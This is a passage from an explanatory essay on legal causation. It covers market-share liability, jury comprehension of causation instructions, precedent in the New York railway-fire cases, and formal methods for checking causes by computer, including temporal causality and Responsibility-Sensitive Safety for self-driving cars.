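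This solution works less well when there are many possible culprits and most are not in court. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies made the drug, and Judith Sindell could not identify which one had made the pills her mother took. The same court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each was liable for a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

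Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffered a $1 million loss from cancer, and one company made a fifth of the pills. If all the pills were equally dangerous, the company would have caused about 200 of the cancers, a loss of $200 million. Under the market-share rule, it pays each daughter $200,000, or $200 million in total. The company pays the right total, although the court has not determined which daughters it harmed.

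The House of Lords changed the causal question in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several men had worked with asbestos for more than one careless employer and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Medical experts could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach of duty to have materially increased the risk of the disease.

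Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the judges limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed that limit for mesothelioma, so a victim could again recover full damages from one employer. Both changes were decisions about who should bear the loss when no one could prove which employer had caused the disease, and neither was based on new medical evidence.

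The European Union has now written similar rules for products that are hard to investigate. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the causal link in either of two situations:

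- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, and she shows that the link is likely.

The second rule can also establish the defect. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a warehouse robot's software makes it brake too late and the robot runs into someone, the first presumption would probably apply. The manufacturer would then have to show that a robot with working software would also have hit that person. This seems fair, since the manufacturer understands the braking system and is likely to have the trace.

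The presumptions leave some vague terms for national courts to interpret. A judge must decide what damage is "typically consistent" with a defect, which raises the familiar problem of how broadly to describe a harm. "Excessive" difficulty will also vary from case to case, but under the directive's preamble, a claimant in an AI case shouldn't have to explain how the system's particular characteristics make causation harder to prove.

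### Do jurors understand the question?

These procedures show that courts can reach a verdict, but not that the verdict is right. To assess that, the first thing to check is whether jurors understand what the judge has asked them.

Robert and Veda Charrow's 1979 study was, according to The Jury Expert (2015), the first empirical psycholinguistic study of standard jury instructions. The Charrows played recordings of 14 standard California civil jury instructions to 35 people whom a Maryland court had called for jury service. Participants heard an instruction twice and then explained it aloud in their own words. They misunderstood the instruction on proximate cause the most. In one experiment, 23% of the participants misunderstood the term itself, taking it to mean "approximate cause", "estimated cause" or something they had made up.

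If 23% of jurors misread the term and a court picks twelve at random, about 96% of juries will include at least one juror who misreads it (1 − 0.77¹² ≈ 0.96). But the other jurors can correct that person, while people explaining an instruction alone in a laboratory have nobody to correct them.

The study later influenced the law it had tested. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, the case about a boy who drowned, the jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. The trial judge had given the proximate cause instruction and refused the parents' request for the substantial factor alternative. The California Supreme Court relied on the Charrows' findings, concluded that the instruction might have misled the jury, and told trial judges to stop using it. An unclear word may well have decided the case, even if each juror had a sensible view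 of how the boy died.

Later studies have found that comprehension of jury instructions is poor but that courts can improve it. Research quoted in Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* found that mock jurors typically understand 50% to 70% of their instructions. The figure depends partly on whether researchers ask for a paraphrase or set a multiple-choice test. In two studies by Randall (2019), one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online, comprehension improved significantly when participants could read the instructions while listening, and when Randall rewrote them with fewer passive verbs and legal expressions. The online participants improved more.

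Courts have been slow to act on such findings. California began a project on its jury instructions in 1997, but Randall describes resistance from the legal profession. Some in the profession treated the old instructions as "sacred texts", and some claimed that the comprehension studies were wrong. Others accepted the studies but doubted that revised instructions would make jurors listen.

Some courts have made jury instructions harder to understand than necessary. *Law Reform by Courts, Legislatures, and Commissions* describes a time when Alabama's civil rules prohibited written copies of the instructions, while Texas required them in criminal trials. Jurors who don't understand the instructions may rely on whoever seems to know the law. *"Proximate cause" in the legal news* describes a juror named Martin who knew some tort law and explained the term to the others. He later wrote about this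 in a law journal, and an appeal court sent the case back for a hearing at which the jurors had to answer questions about his explanation.

### Would a judge have agreed?

Researchers usually can't check a jury's verdict against the true answer, because they don't know it. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared juries' verdicts with judges' opinions instead. Judges across the United States filled in questionnaires about jury trials they had presided over, stating how they would have decided without a jury. In about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed on liability 78% of the time. In 12% of trials only the jury favoured the claimant, and in 10% only the judge did.

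Their main study, of 3,576 criminal trials, also found about 78% agreement, although in these trials the juries were more lenient than the judges. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of it with more than 300 criminal trials from four places and found essentially the same rate of agreement.

Juries that had entirely misunderstood their task would not agree with judges so often, but this agreement is only weak evidence that the verdicts were accurate. If each civil trial had one right answer, either the judge or the jury was wrong in the 22% of trials where they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 11%. It could have been much higher, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading expert can make the same mistake.

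The figures also measure agreement on the whole verdict. In many civil trials, the parties mainly dispute who was careless, and agreement about that doesn't show that judges and juries agree about difficult causal questions. A study limited to cases like K.G.M.'s might find a much lower rate of agreement.

### Policy under the name of causation

An Indiana committee replaced "proximate cause" with "responsible cause" in the state's plain-English jury instructions, according to Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Judges Association*. Jurors will probably find the new phrase easier to understand, but using it comes close to asking them directly whom they want to hold responsible. Some legal theorists think courts have always done this.

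Henry Edgerton was one of the American Legal Realists, who believed that judges' views of policy explained their decisions better than the official rules did. In 1924 he pointed out that when two careless people started fires that merged and burned down a house, courts of his day called each fire a cause. When one of the fires had a natural or innocent origin, they held that the careless person's fire was not a cause, although the two situations are physically the same. Edgerton concluded that even factual cause depended on "our free and independent sense of justice", and perhaps on the interests of society.

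Wex Malone reached a similar conclusion in 1956 by studying how people pick out "the cause" of an event from its many conditions. He found that their choices depended on practical interests and decided that causation involved nothing more. Mark Kelman, a member of the Critical Legal Studies movement, argued in 1987 that the NESS test fails and that factual cause is therefore not a matter of fact.

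The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that liability need not follow causation if the aim is to use resources efficiently. When bargaining is difficult, the law should instead put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If a warehouse could prevent collisions by spending $20 on a barrier or $100 on slowing its robots, the efficient rule would make whoever controls the barrier pay. Guido Calabresi and other scholars of law and economics accordingly treat an act as a cause if it raised the probability of the harm, because discouraging such acts prevents harm.

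Michael Moore answers these arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks Malone explained only why people emphasize one cause over another. The traffic engineer and the psychologist who pick out different causes of a crash can still agree that the road and the breakup both contributed. Kelman's conclusion doesn't follow either, because a flaw in one definition of causation doesn't prove that there is nothing to define.

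Moore replies that the economists don't need to be sceptics. If the purpose of tort law is to create good incentives, courts can use "cause" to mean "raised the probability", whatever causation really is. If the purpose is to make people repair the harm they have done, courts need to know who actually did it. The fire that arrives an hour late shows the difference. Lighting it raised the chance that the house would burn down, so an economist might reasonably want to make the person who lit it pay. But that person has no damage to repair, because the house had already burned down when the fire arrived.

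Wright replies to Edgerton that the courts had confused whether a fire was a cause with whether the person who started it should be liable. Under the NESS test, each of the merged fires was a cause, however the other started. A court that refused damages because the other fire was natural was deciding that the owner would have been no better off without the careless one. That may be a good reason to limit liability, but the careless fire was still a cause of the house burning. According to Moore's entry, Edgerton's pattern has also largely disappeared, and courts now almost always impose liability even when the other sufficient cause was natural.

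The sceptics are right that part of a jury's decision is a value judgement. Whether a robot in a busy aisle should travel at 5 km/h or 6 depends on how much delay is worth accepting for safety, and no experiment could show that either answer is correct. But once a court has chosen 6, the distance the speeding robot would have needed to stop from that speed depends on its brakes. A jury that got this distance wrong would be mistaken, however much the injured person deserved the money.

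K.G.M.'s jurors faced both kinds of question. There is presumably an answer to whether she would have been healthier with a more carefully designed Instagram, even if nobody ever learns it. The jurors also had to decide whether the difference was large enough to be "substantial", and that question had no answer until they decided it.

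## Fixed rules and precedent

A jury verdict like the one in K.G.M.'s case doesn't bind later juries, but judges have made causal limits more predictable. Sometimes they adopt a fixed rule that replaces the causal question with something easy to check, such as a date. More often they follow precedent, meaning earlier decisions on similar facts.

### A year and a day

For centuries, English and American courts would not convict anyone of murder if the victim lived more than a year and a day after the injury. The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* describes this rule as a conclusive presumption that the defendant's act did not cause the death. A program could apply the rule using only the dates of the injury and the death.

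The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) traces the period to a statute of 1278, which gave a victim's relatives a year and a day to start a private prosecution. By 1557, a textbook treated the time limit as part of the definition of homicide. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Year-and-a-Day-Rule* (2002) gives three justifications for the rule: medieval doctors could not reliably trace a death to an old wound, juries heard no expert witnesses, and the rule spared some defendants when every homicide carried the death penalty.

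The fixed rule gave certainty, but it also produced some plainly false verdicts. In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had beaten his baby in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died the following March. The trial judge told the jury they could convict even if the first beating had caused the death. The appeal court called this a mistake, because after so long the death "must be attributed to some other cause".

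Better medicine made such results more likely. A robber left Pamela Banyard with irreversible brain damage, and she died in 1988 after 18 months in a coma. Her attacker got ten years for attempted murder and robbery, but the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong points out that he would have received a life sentence if she had died after 11 months. Michigan's supreme court worried in 1982 that families might have to choose between ending life support and letting a killer escape a murder charge.

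Even the start date of the period could be unclear. If a bomb explodes a year after someone plants it, the period could run from the planting or from the injury. Lawyers thought it ran from the injury, but nobody was certain.

An English law reform committee defended the rule in 1980, arguing that nobody should remain at risk of a murder charge almost indefinitely. That is a reason for a time limit on prosecutions, but it has nothing to do with what caused the death. At least 32 American states had dropped the rule by 2002, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission. In California and Britain, the date of death still matters but no longer decides the case by itself. California presumes that a killing is not criminal if the victim survives for more than three years and a day, but prosecutors can rebut that presumption. Britain requires the Attorney General's consent to prosecute when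 more than three years separate the injury from the death.

### The last wrongdoer and the first house

Another old rule held only the last wrongdoer liable. It excused a careless defendant if someone else's wrongful act came between the carelessness and the harm. A program could work backwards through the trace from the harm and stop at the first human act that someone had marked as wrongful.

The rule gave claimants a single person to sue, but it let a small mistake excuse a much worse earlier one. In *Derdiarian*, it would have excused the contractor with the flimsy barrier, because the driver had neglected to take his medicine. Courts relied on the rule less as they became more willing to hold people liable for failing to guard against others' wrongdoing, and as statutes let them divide a loss among several wrongdoers. Under the old rule, the cab company in *Garcia* would have paid nothing,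 because the attacker acted last.

The third rule comes from railway fires. In July 1854, a badly managed or defective engine set fire to the New York Central's woodshed in Syracuse, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co* (1866), the New York Court of Appeals denied the owner compensation. Judge Hunt asked what would happen if a fire spread from A's house to B's and so on to Z's. He thought a railway should pay for a house on which its sparks landed, because such a house can be expected to burn. Whether the fire then reached a second house depended on the heat, the wind and the building materials, which the railway did not control. In *Ryan*, the first building was the railway's own shed, so the neighbour's house counted as the second.

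Hunt also argued on practical grounds that people can insure their own houses but not their neighbours', and that no private fortune could pay for a burned city. The rule gave insurers and railways a limit on liability that they could check by finding out which building had caught fire first.

Five years later, the Illinois Supreme Court's *Fent v. Toledo, Peoria & Warsaw Railway Co* (1871) rejected the rule. Chief Justice Lawrence imagined a fire that burns a forty-acre field beside a railway. Under the rule, the railway pays for all forty acres if A owns the whole field, but if A owns the nearer half and B the other, B gets nothing, although the fire is the same. Lawrence also saw no reason to spread a loss among a hundred innocent victims to protect the company that caused it from ruinous liability, and added that he had never heard of a locomotive burning down a town. His court told juries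 to ask instead whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the loss.

### Four fires in New York

New York's judges kept part of the rule and changed the rest case by case. In a common-law system, a court must follow the decisions of higher courts in the same jurisdiction, and a state's highest court usually follows its own. What binds is the part of a decision that was needed to settle the case. Judges call any other remarks dicta and may ignore them. Given a new harm, a judge works roughly as follows:

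1. Find earlier decisions about similar harms, and separate what each one decided from its dicta.
2. List the differences between the old facts and the new ones.
3. Ask whether any difference matters, given the reasons for the earlier decision.
4. If none matters, reach the same result. Otherwise, "distinguish" the earlier case by stating the difference, which later judges will then have to consider.

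The Court of Appeals went through these steps in *Webb v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburgh Railroad* (1872). During a drought, with a strong wind blowing, an engine dropped a hot coal on a railway tie. The fire spread to a second tie, then to dry weeds that the company had let accumulate, then to its fence and Webb's adjoining woods. The company relied on *Ryan* to argue that the damage was too remote.

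Judge Folger accepted *Ryan*'s definition of remote damage as damage that is not an ordinary and expected result of the careless act, but he noted that the house in *Ryan* had not stood on adjoining land. He also rejected the company's description of its carelessness as dropping a coal, because the company had dropped it in a drought, beside a trail of dry weeds, with the wind blowing towards the woods. With those facts included in the description, anyone would have expected a fire in the woods.

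*Hoffman v. King* (1899) tested how far this went. A fire from a railway crossed about two miles of other people's forest and destroyed $75 worth of Mrs. Hoffman's trees and fences. Lawyers had read a remark in an earlier opinion, that intervening land "alone is not decisive", as a new rule. The majority dismissed the remark as dictum because nobody had raised the point at the earlier trial. They allowed recovery only for land adjoining the defendant's, since one jury might otherwise draw the line at one mile and another at ten.

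Judge Vann's dissent shows how much the result depends on the third step. *Ryan* limited liability because a city fire could lead to ruinous claims. Vann saw no reason to apply that limit to forest, which is worth much less. The majority answered that wooden towns burn much as forests do, and that judges should not make exceptions without a real need.

In *Homac Corporation v. Sun Oil Co.* (1932), a petrol tank exploded in Syracuse, and the fire jumped a 66-foot dirt street to the plaintiff's buildings. The city may have owned the land under the street, in which case the two properties did not adjoin. The court looked at the reason for the limit in *Hoffman*, where other people's land had carried the fire. Nothing in the street had burned, so the street had no part in causing the damage, and Sun Oil had to pay.

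| Case | How the fire reached the claimant's property | Could the claimant recover? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan* (1866) | From the railway's shed, across 130 feet | No |
| *Webb* (1872) | Through ties, weeds and a fence on railway land | Yes |
| *Hoffman* (1899) | Through two miles of other people's forest | No |
| *Homac* (1932) | Across a street where nothing burned | Yes |

The definition hardly changed. Judges kept asking whether the damage was a natural and expected result, and they could reach either answer by describing the fire more broadly or more narrowly. After *Homac*, a New York lawyer knew that the relevant description was whether the fire had burned a third person's land on its way to the claimant's. The fire's length and the number of objects it burned or buildings it destroyed no longer decided the case. In *Hughes* and *Doughty*, by contrast, the word "kind" had left judges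 to choose the description.

But the answer came slowly. As far as the judge in *Homac* knew, the court had never ruled on an unburned strip of land before, and it did so then only because a tank happened to explode beside a street.

Other courts settled on different descriptions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milwaukee and Saint Paul Railway Company v. Kellogg* (1876), sparks from a steamboat set fire to a 120-foot wooden grain elevator, and a gale carried the fire to a sawmill 538 feet away. The Court left proximate cause to the jury, which found for the mill's owner. A law review comment, *Negligence—Proximate Cause—Spreading Fires*, reports that a Missouri railway had to pay for a fire that travelled eight miles. It also reports that a federal court refused to apply New York's limit to a fire in New York, so the result could depend on which court the claimant chose.

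### From cases to a Restatement

The American Law Institute publishes its Restatements because nobody can read every decision from fifty states. The drafters study the cases, state the rule they find in a sentence or two, and add comments and illustrations. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), for example, Judge Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue" and held wrongdoers accountable to rescuers even if they had not foreseen one. Later courts therefore did not have to ask whether a defendant could have predicted that a particular passer-by would help. Section 32 of the Restatement (Third) condenses this into a rule that a person who wrongfully endangers someone is liable for harm to a rescuer if the harm arises from a risk inherent in the rescue. In *Garcia*, Justice Hood gave the example of lightning striking someone who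 is trying to put out a house fire, which would fall outside such a limit.

The summary is much shorter than the cases, but it leaves out the facts that show how to apply it. For example, a judge can't tell from section 32 whether to treat the attack in *Garcia* as one event or three.

States can reject a Restatement. Steenson reports in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* that Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have accepted the Restatement (Third)'s removal of foreseeability from the question of duty, while Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have rejected it. Delaware's supreme court did so in a case about a woman whose husband had brought asbestos home on his work clothes. The court called adopting the new Restatement "too wide a leap" and feared having to create duties that it had always left to the legislature, such as a tavern owner's duty to people injured by drunk customers. Steenson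 thinks this fear was misplaced, because the Restatement lets courts limit duties for policy reasons.

Some scholars object that the drafters went beyond summarizing. Robertson (2009) argues that a restatement should not lightly discard an established doctrine. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) would have preferred the drafters to state the existing concepts and criticize them in the commentary. This is a fair complaint about the title "Restatement", but a summary can't always be neutral. Anyone summarizing the fire cases in 1900 would have had to choose between New York's limit and the rule that most other states used.

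### Can a judge always find a difference?

No two accidents are identical, so a judge who dislikes a precedent can look for a difference and call it important. In *Webb*, for example, Folger distinguished *Ryan* on the question of whether the house in that case stood on adjoining land. The court in *Homac* later checked the old record and found that nobody had ever established whether it did.

Defenders of precedent can reply that the judge had to give his reason publicly and that later judges held the court to it. Mrs. Hoffman lost 27 years later because of the same boundary that had helped Webb. A judge who invents a difference to help one claimant risks harming others. That risk discourages careless distinctions, but it didn't prevent this one, and the mistake went uncorrected for sixty years.

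Precedent also preserves rules that judges know to be poor. The majority in *Hoffman* admitted that its limit "may be somewhat arbitrary", but the New York Court of Appeals called it workable in 1915. The usual defence is that people rely on settled law, for example when deciding how much insurance to buy. Courts can narrow a bad rule, as in *Homac*, or abolish it.

Abolishing a rule can be unfair to the defendant whose case prompts the change. Tennessee's supreme court abolished the year-and-a-day rule in 1999 and applied the change to Wilbert Rogers, whose victim had already died. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), calling it "a routine exercise of common law decisionmaking". The UK Parliament avoided this problem by keeping the old rule for acts committed before its statute passed.

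### What a decision-maker would need from old cases

A lawyer reading *Ryan* knows to check whether later judges have narrowed it. Someone without that training, who had only a list of accidents and verdicts, might match a new fire to *Ryan* because both started in a shed. The New York cases suggest what else each entry should contain:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The facts, including those that nobody established | A reader relies on a guess, as Folger did about the land in *Ryan* |
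| The point decided, separate from other remarks | A remark passes for a rule, as it did before *Hoffman* |
| The reason, and which changes in the facts would have changed the result | A reader treats the bare street in *Homac* like the burning forest in *Hoffman* |
| The descriptions that the court rejected | The next defendant says again that it only dropped a coal |
| Where and from when the decision applies, and whether a later one narrowed it | A reader follows *Ryan* in Illinois, or in New York after *Webb* |

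The entry on reasons is probably the most useful and the hardest to write. The Supreme Court came close to providing such an entry in *Milwaukee* when it noted that the consequences would have been very different with less wind, a low stone elevator, a wet season or less combustible lumber.

The collection also needs both cases that allowed recovery and cases that denied it. A reader who saw only *Hoffman* might conclude that any gap between two properties prevents recovery, while one who saw only *Homac* might conclude that no gap does.

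Suppose a robot's battery catches fire in a warehouse that several firms share. The heat sets off the landlord's sprinklers, and the water ruins paper belonging to another firm, whose bay doesn't burn. The sprinklers resemble the forest in *Hoffman* because they belong to a third party and carry the harm. But the case also resembles *Homac* because no one else's property burns along the way. The four cases don't settle which resemblance matters more, so somebody has to decide. That person should record whether the landlord's ownership of the sprinklers mattered, because the robot's operator may own the sprinklers in the next fire.

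## Which legal tests a machine can check

Suppose the firm with the ruined paper asks a program instead of a judge whether the robot's battery fire caused the damage. The trace shows the battery overheating and the sprinklers coming on 40 seconds later, but not whether a faulty sensor would have set them off that night anyway.

### One trace, two systems

Better logging can't fully solve this problem. For example, a robot can enter an aisle or wait at the entrance, and a pallet inside the aisle hangs over the edge of a rack. In System 1, the pallet falls only if the robot's vibration dislodges it. In System 2, the pallet is already slipping and will fall whatever the robot does.

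| Robot's choice | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enters | Pallet falls | Pallet falls |
| Waits | Pallet stays up | Pallet falls |

System 1 and System 2 produce the same trace: robot at the entrance, robot in the aisle, pallet on the floor. To apply the but-for test, a program replaces "enters" with "waits", follows the system's transitions from there, and checks whether the pallet still falls. The pallet stays up in System 1, so entering was a cause, but it still falls in System 2, so entering was not. A program that reads only the trace has to give the same answer for both systems, so it will be wrong about one of them.

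A sensor might have recorded that the pallet was already slipping. But to conclude that the pallet would have fallen without the robot, the program needs a causal model of how far a pallet can tip before it falls.

Computer scientists distinguish requirements on single runs, such as "No moving robot comes within half a metre of a person", from hyperproperties, which compare several runs. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* that but-for causation is a hyperproperty.

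Du and Chen demonstrate the problem with pairs of simulated robot accidents whose message records are identical. In one accident of each pair, two commands each had an effect sufficient for the harm. In the other, a lockout stopped the second command from having any effect. Methods that used only the messages gave both accidents the same verdict, so they got one wrong. Du and Chen's system distinguished them every time because it also checks whether each command's intended effect occurred.

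Language models acting as judges were also given 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. They blamed somebody in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

### Comparing runs automatically

Coenen and colleagues developed a way to make such comparisons for systems that run indefinitely, such as controllers. Their theory, temporal causality, deals with causes and effects that extend over time, such as "the alarm sounds at some point" or "the switch is always on". Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, give three conditions for one such property to cause another:

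- The observed run has both properties.
- The runs most similar to it that lack the cause also lack the effect.
- No narrower property meets the other two conditions.

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a system that has two inputs, x and y, which we can think of as switches, and an output, which we can think of as an alarm. The alarm sounds at some point if y is on at the first step or x is on at any step. In the observed run, x is on at every step and y never is. Three properties might seem to be the cause of the alarm:

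| Proposed cause | Most similar runs without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x is on at every step | x is off for one step, and the alarm still sounds | Too narrow |
| x is on at some step | x is never on, y stays off, and the alarm is silent | The cause |
| y is on at the first step, or x is on at some step | Both stay off, and the alarm is silent | Broader than necessary |

The alarm would also have sounded if x had stayed off and y had come on. The check excludes that run because it changes both switches when changing one is enough. Which runs are excluded depends on a measure of similarity that the user supplies. Here, one run is closer to the observed run than another if it changes only some of the inputs that the other changes. Courts make a similar choice when they decide what to hold fixed in the baseline.

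Coenen and colleagues showed that a model checker, a program that tests a formula against every possible run of a system, can decide whether a proposed cause is correct. Finkbeiner and colleagues present a tool called CORP that finds the cause itself. They also repaired a gap in the original definition, which didn't handle cases where no run is the most similar to the observed one. For example, if the proposed change is that x eventually goes off for good, then for any run where this happens, another run where it happens one step later is closer to the observed run.

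Carelli and colleagues show that if the effect is something that happens at some point, such as a collision, then the cause is also something that happens at some point. A finite stretch of the run is therefore enough to confirm that the cause was present, which should help accident investigators.

The method changes only inputs. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) explains that this is simple because inputs do not depend on one another. This assumption suits people poorly, because they react to what happens around them. If a warehouse worker's movements are an input, the program holds them fixed when it slows the robot down, so she never uses the extra half-second to step back. To let her react, the engineer has to make her part of the system and specify how she behaves.

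Chance is also a problem, because under the definition there is no cause if the same inputs could have led to a run without the effect. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip on a wet floor might therefore crash without any input counting as the cause. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) develops a definition for models in which causes do not determine their effects.

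### A program for the NESS test

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) implements a version of the NESS test in answer set programming. The programmer states facts and rules, and a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits them.

In their example, a village draws its drinking water from a lake, and its treatment plant can't make the water drinkable once pollution reaches a threshold. A loudspeaker factory discharges enough waste to reach the threshold. A few hours later, a medicine factory discharges just as much because its own waste treatment has broken down. The village is left without drinking water. Under the but-for test, neither factory is a cause, because either discharge alone would have been enough.

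The program describes each event by its preconditions and effects, and tracks which effects changed anything. Someone who presses a light switch when the light is already on has performed the action without turning on the light. Likewise, the lake was already over the threshold when the medicine factory's waste arrived, so only the loudspeaker factory counts as a cause. If both factories discharge at the same time, both count.

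Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the causes that meet their definition. The proof doesn't cover their description of the lake, which records only whether pollution is above the threshold. If they had recorded the amount, the second discharge would also have changed the recorded state, and the modeler would have needed another way to exclude it.

The program also assumes that time moves in steps and that nothing happens by chance. It leaves out proximate cause because Sarmiento and colleagues follow Wright in treating it as a policy question.

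### How long the checks take

The but-for test needs only one re-run for each alternative value of the conduct, but the NESS test can require a search through combinations of other factors. Suppose our shelf, which holds up to 500 kg, collapses under several loads, one of them a 1 kg parcel. If all the weights are whole kilograms, the parcel was a NESS cause if and only if some of the other loads add up to exactly 500 kg, because adding the parcel then takes that set over the limit.

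- With other loads of 300, 200 and 200 kg, the parcel is a cause, because 300 + 200 = 500.
- With other loads of 300 and 300 kg, it is not, because no combination makes 500.

Finding such a combination is a problem called subset sum. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody has found a method that is fast for every large case. A program can still handle ordinary warehouse weights easily by going through the possible totals kilogram by kilogram. The example raises more doubt about the NESS test itself than about its running time, because it is hard to see why the parcel's causal role should depend on whether the other loads happen to add up to exactly 500.

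The Halpern–Pearl definitions are harder to apply in general, because the program also has to search for variables to hold fixed:

| Definition | Difficulty of checking one proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if every variable has two values; Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | DP-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ is a class of problems in which even checking a proposed answer can take a long search. D₂ᴾ combines a problem of that kind with one that requires showing that no answer exists. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) introduced D₂ᴾ in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* to describe the complexity of the updated definition.

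The modified Halpern-Pearl definition is easier to check because it holds other variables only at their actual values. According to *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), checking it is DP-complete and has two parts, an NP-complete search for variables to hold fixed and a check that no smaller set of events would qualify as the cause. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an act harmed someone, under their definition of harm, is also DP-complete.

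These are worst cases, and many engineering models are much simpler. In fault trees, an additional component failure never repairs the system. For these models, a result of Caltais and colleagues gives a quick check for the modified definition. Suppose that at the Utrecht lock the power is out, the public is silent and the operator is away. Are the power failure and the public's silence together a cause of the lock's failure to open?

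1. Undo both, and the lock opens.
2. Put back only the power failure, and the lock stays shut.
3. Put back only the silence, and the lock stays shut, because the operator is still away.

So the two together are a cause. Checking a combination of k failures this way takes k + 1 re-runs.

Working out a cause that unfolds over time takes much more computation than checking one. Carelli and colleagues construct systems in which the description of the cause at least doubles in size with each added state. An investigator can often avoid such cases by narrowing the search. Du and Chen, for instance, consider only the messages with a recorded connection to the harm.

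### Fault as a distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, avoided most of this computation by writing down what a careful car does instead of searching for causes after a crash. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted a self-driving car never to cause an accident, an aim close to the warehouse engineer's.

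Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. It starts from five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken." For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule becomes a minimum distance:

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
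- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres and the front car covers 25, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

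If the gap becomes smaller than that, the rear car must give the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that fails to respond properly before a collision is responsible for it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The proof covers every possible run, so afterwards a program can check a car's conduct from its trace alone. This is an advantage, but the program checks whether the car breached the rule, not whether the breach caused a collision.

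A car can be responsible under RSS even when its breach was not a but-for cause of the collision. Suppose the gap is 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the model assumes. The front car stops in 20 metres, which leaves the rear car 60.4 metres. If the rear car was accelerating at the start, it needs 65.4 metres even with a proper response, so it will crash. If it brakes at 3.9 m/s² instead of 4, it is responsible under RSS (perhaps along with the front car), although braking at 4 m/s² would not have prevented the collision.

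The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. If b is 6 m/s² instead of 4, it falls to 22 metres. If B is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the distance rises to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. They acknowledge that the meaning of reasonable care changes over time and that court decisions clarify it.

RSS has had considerable influence. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives machine-checked proofs of its safety rules. The IEEE standard on assumptions about other road users covers similar parameters, and IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing and validating their values. In June 2026, Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* named RSS as one of two key safety frameworks for its robotaxis.

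*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a logical introduction to the model, treats the safety proofs as rigorous but the arguments about responsibility as informal, because the principles behind those arguments have no formal definition. The paper also has to assume that no comet hits the road, which none of the five rules states.

The best-known technical criticism comes from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), a joint project that included an Intel engineer. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* found that the distance formula compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car has much better brakes, with b = 8 and B = 4, and isn't accelerating. At 20 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But with no gap it would hit the front car before stopping, so it actually needs about a metre. Koopman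 and colleagues add a term for such cases.

Koopman and colleagues object more broadly that a car rarely has the true values to put into the formula. Rain, worn tyres, a slope or a bend can all reduce braking. If b falls from 4 to 2 m/s² in our example, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 95.5 metres. A car that always used worst-case values would keep such large gaps that few people would want it. But they warn that choosing a "worst" value that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem." They would divide driving conditions into many narrow categories and prove safety within each, leaving uncertainty about whether the car has picked the right category.

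### What a program needs for each doctrine

RSS works because it replaces a broad legal duty with measurable quantities. The table shows how far the same can be done for the other doctrines.

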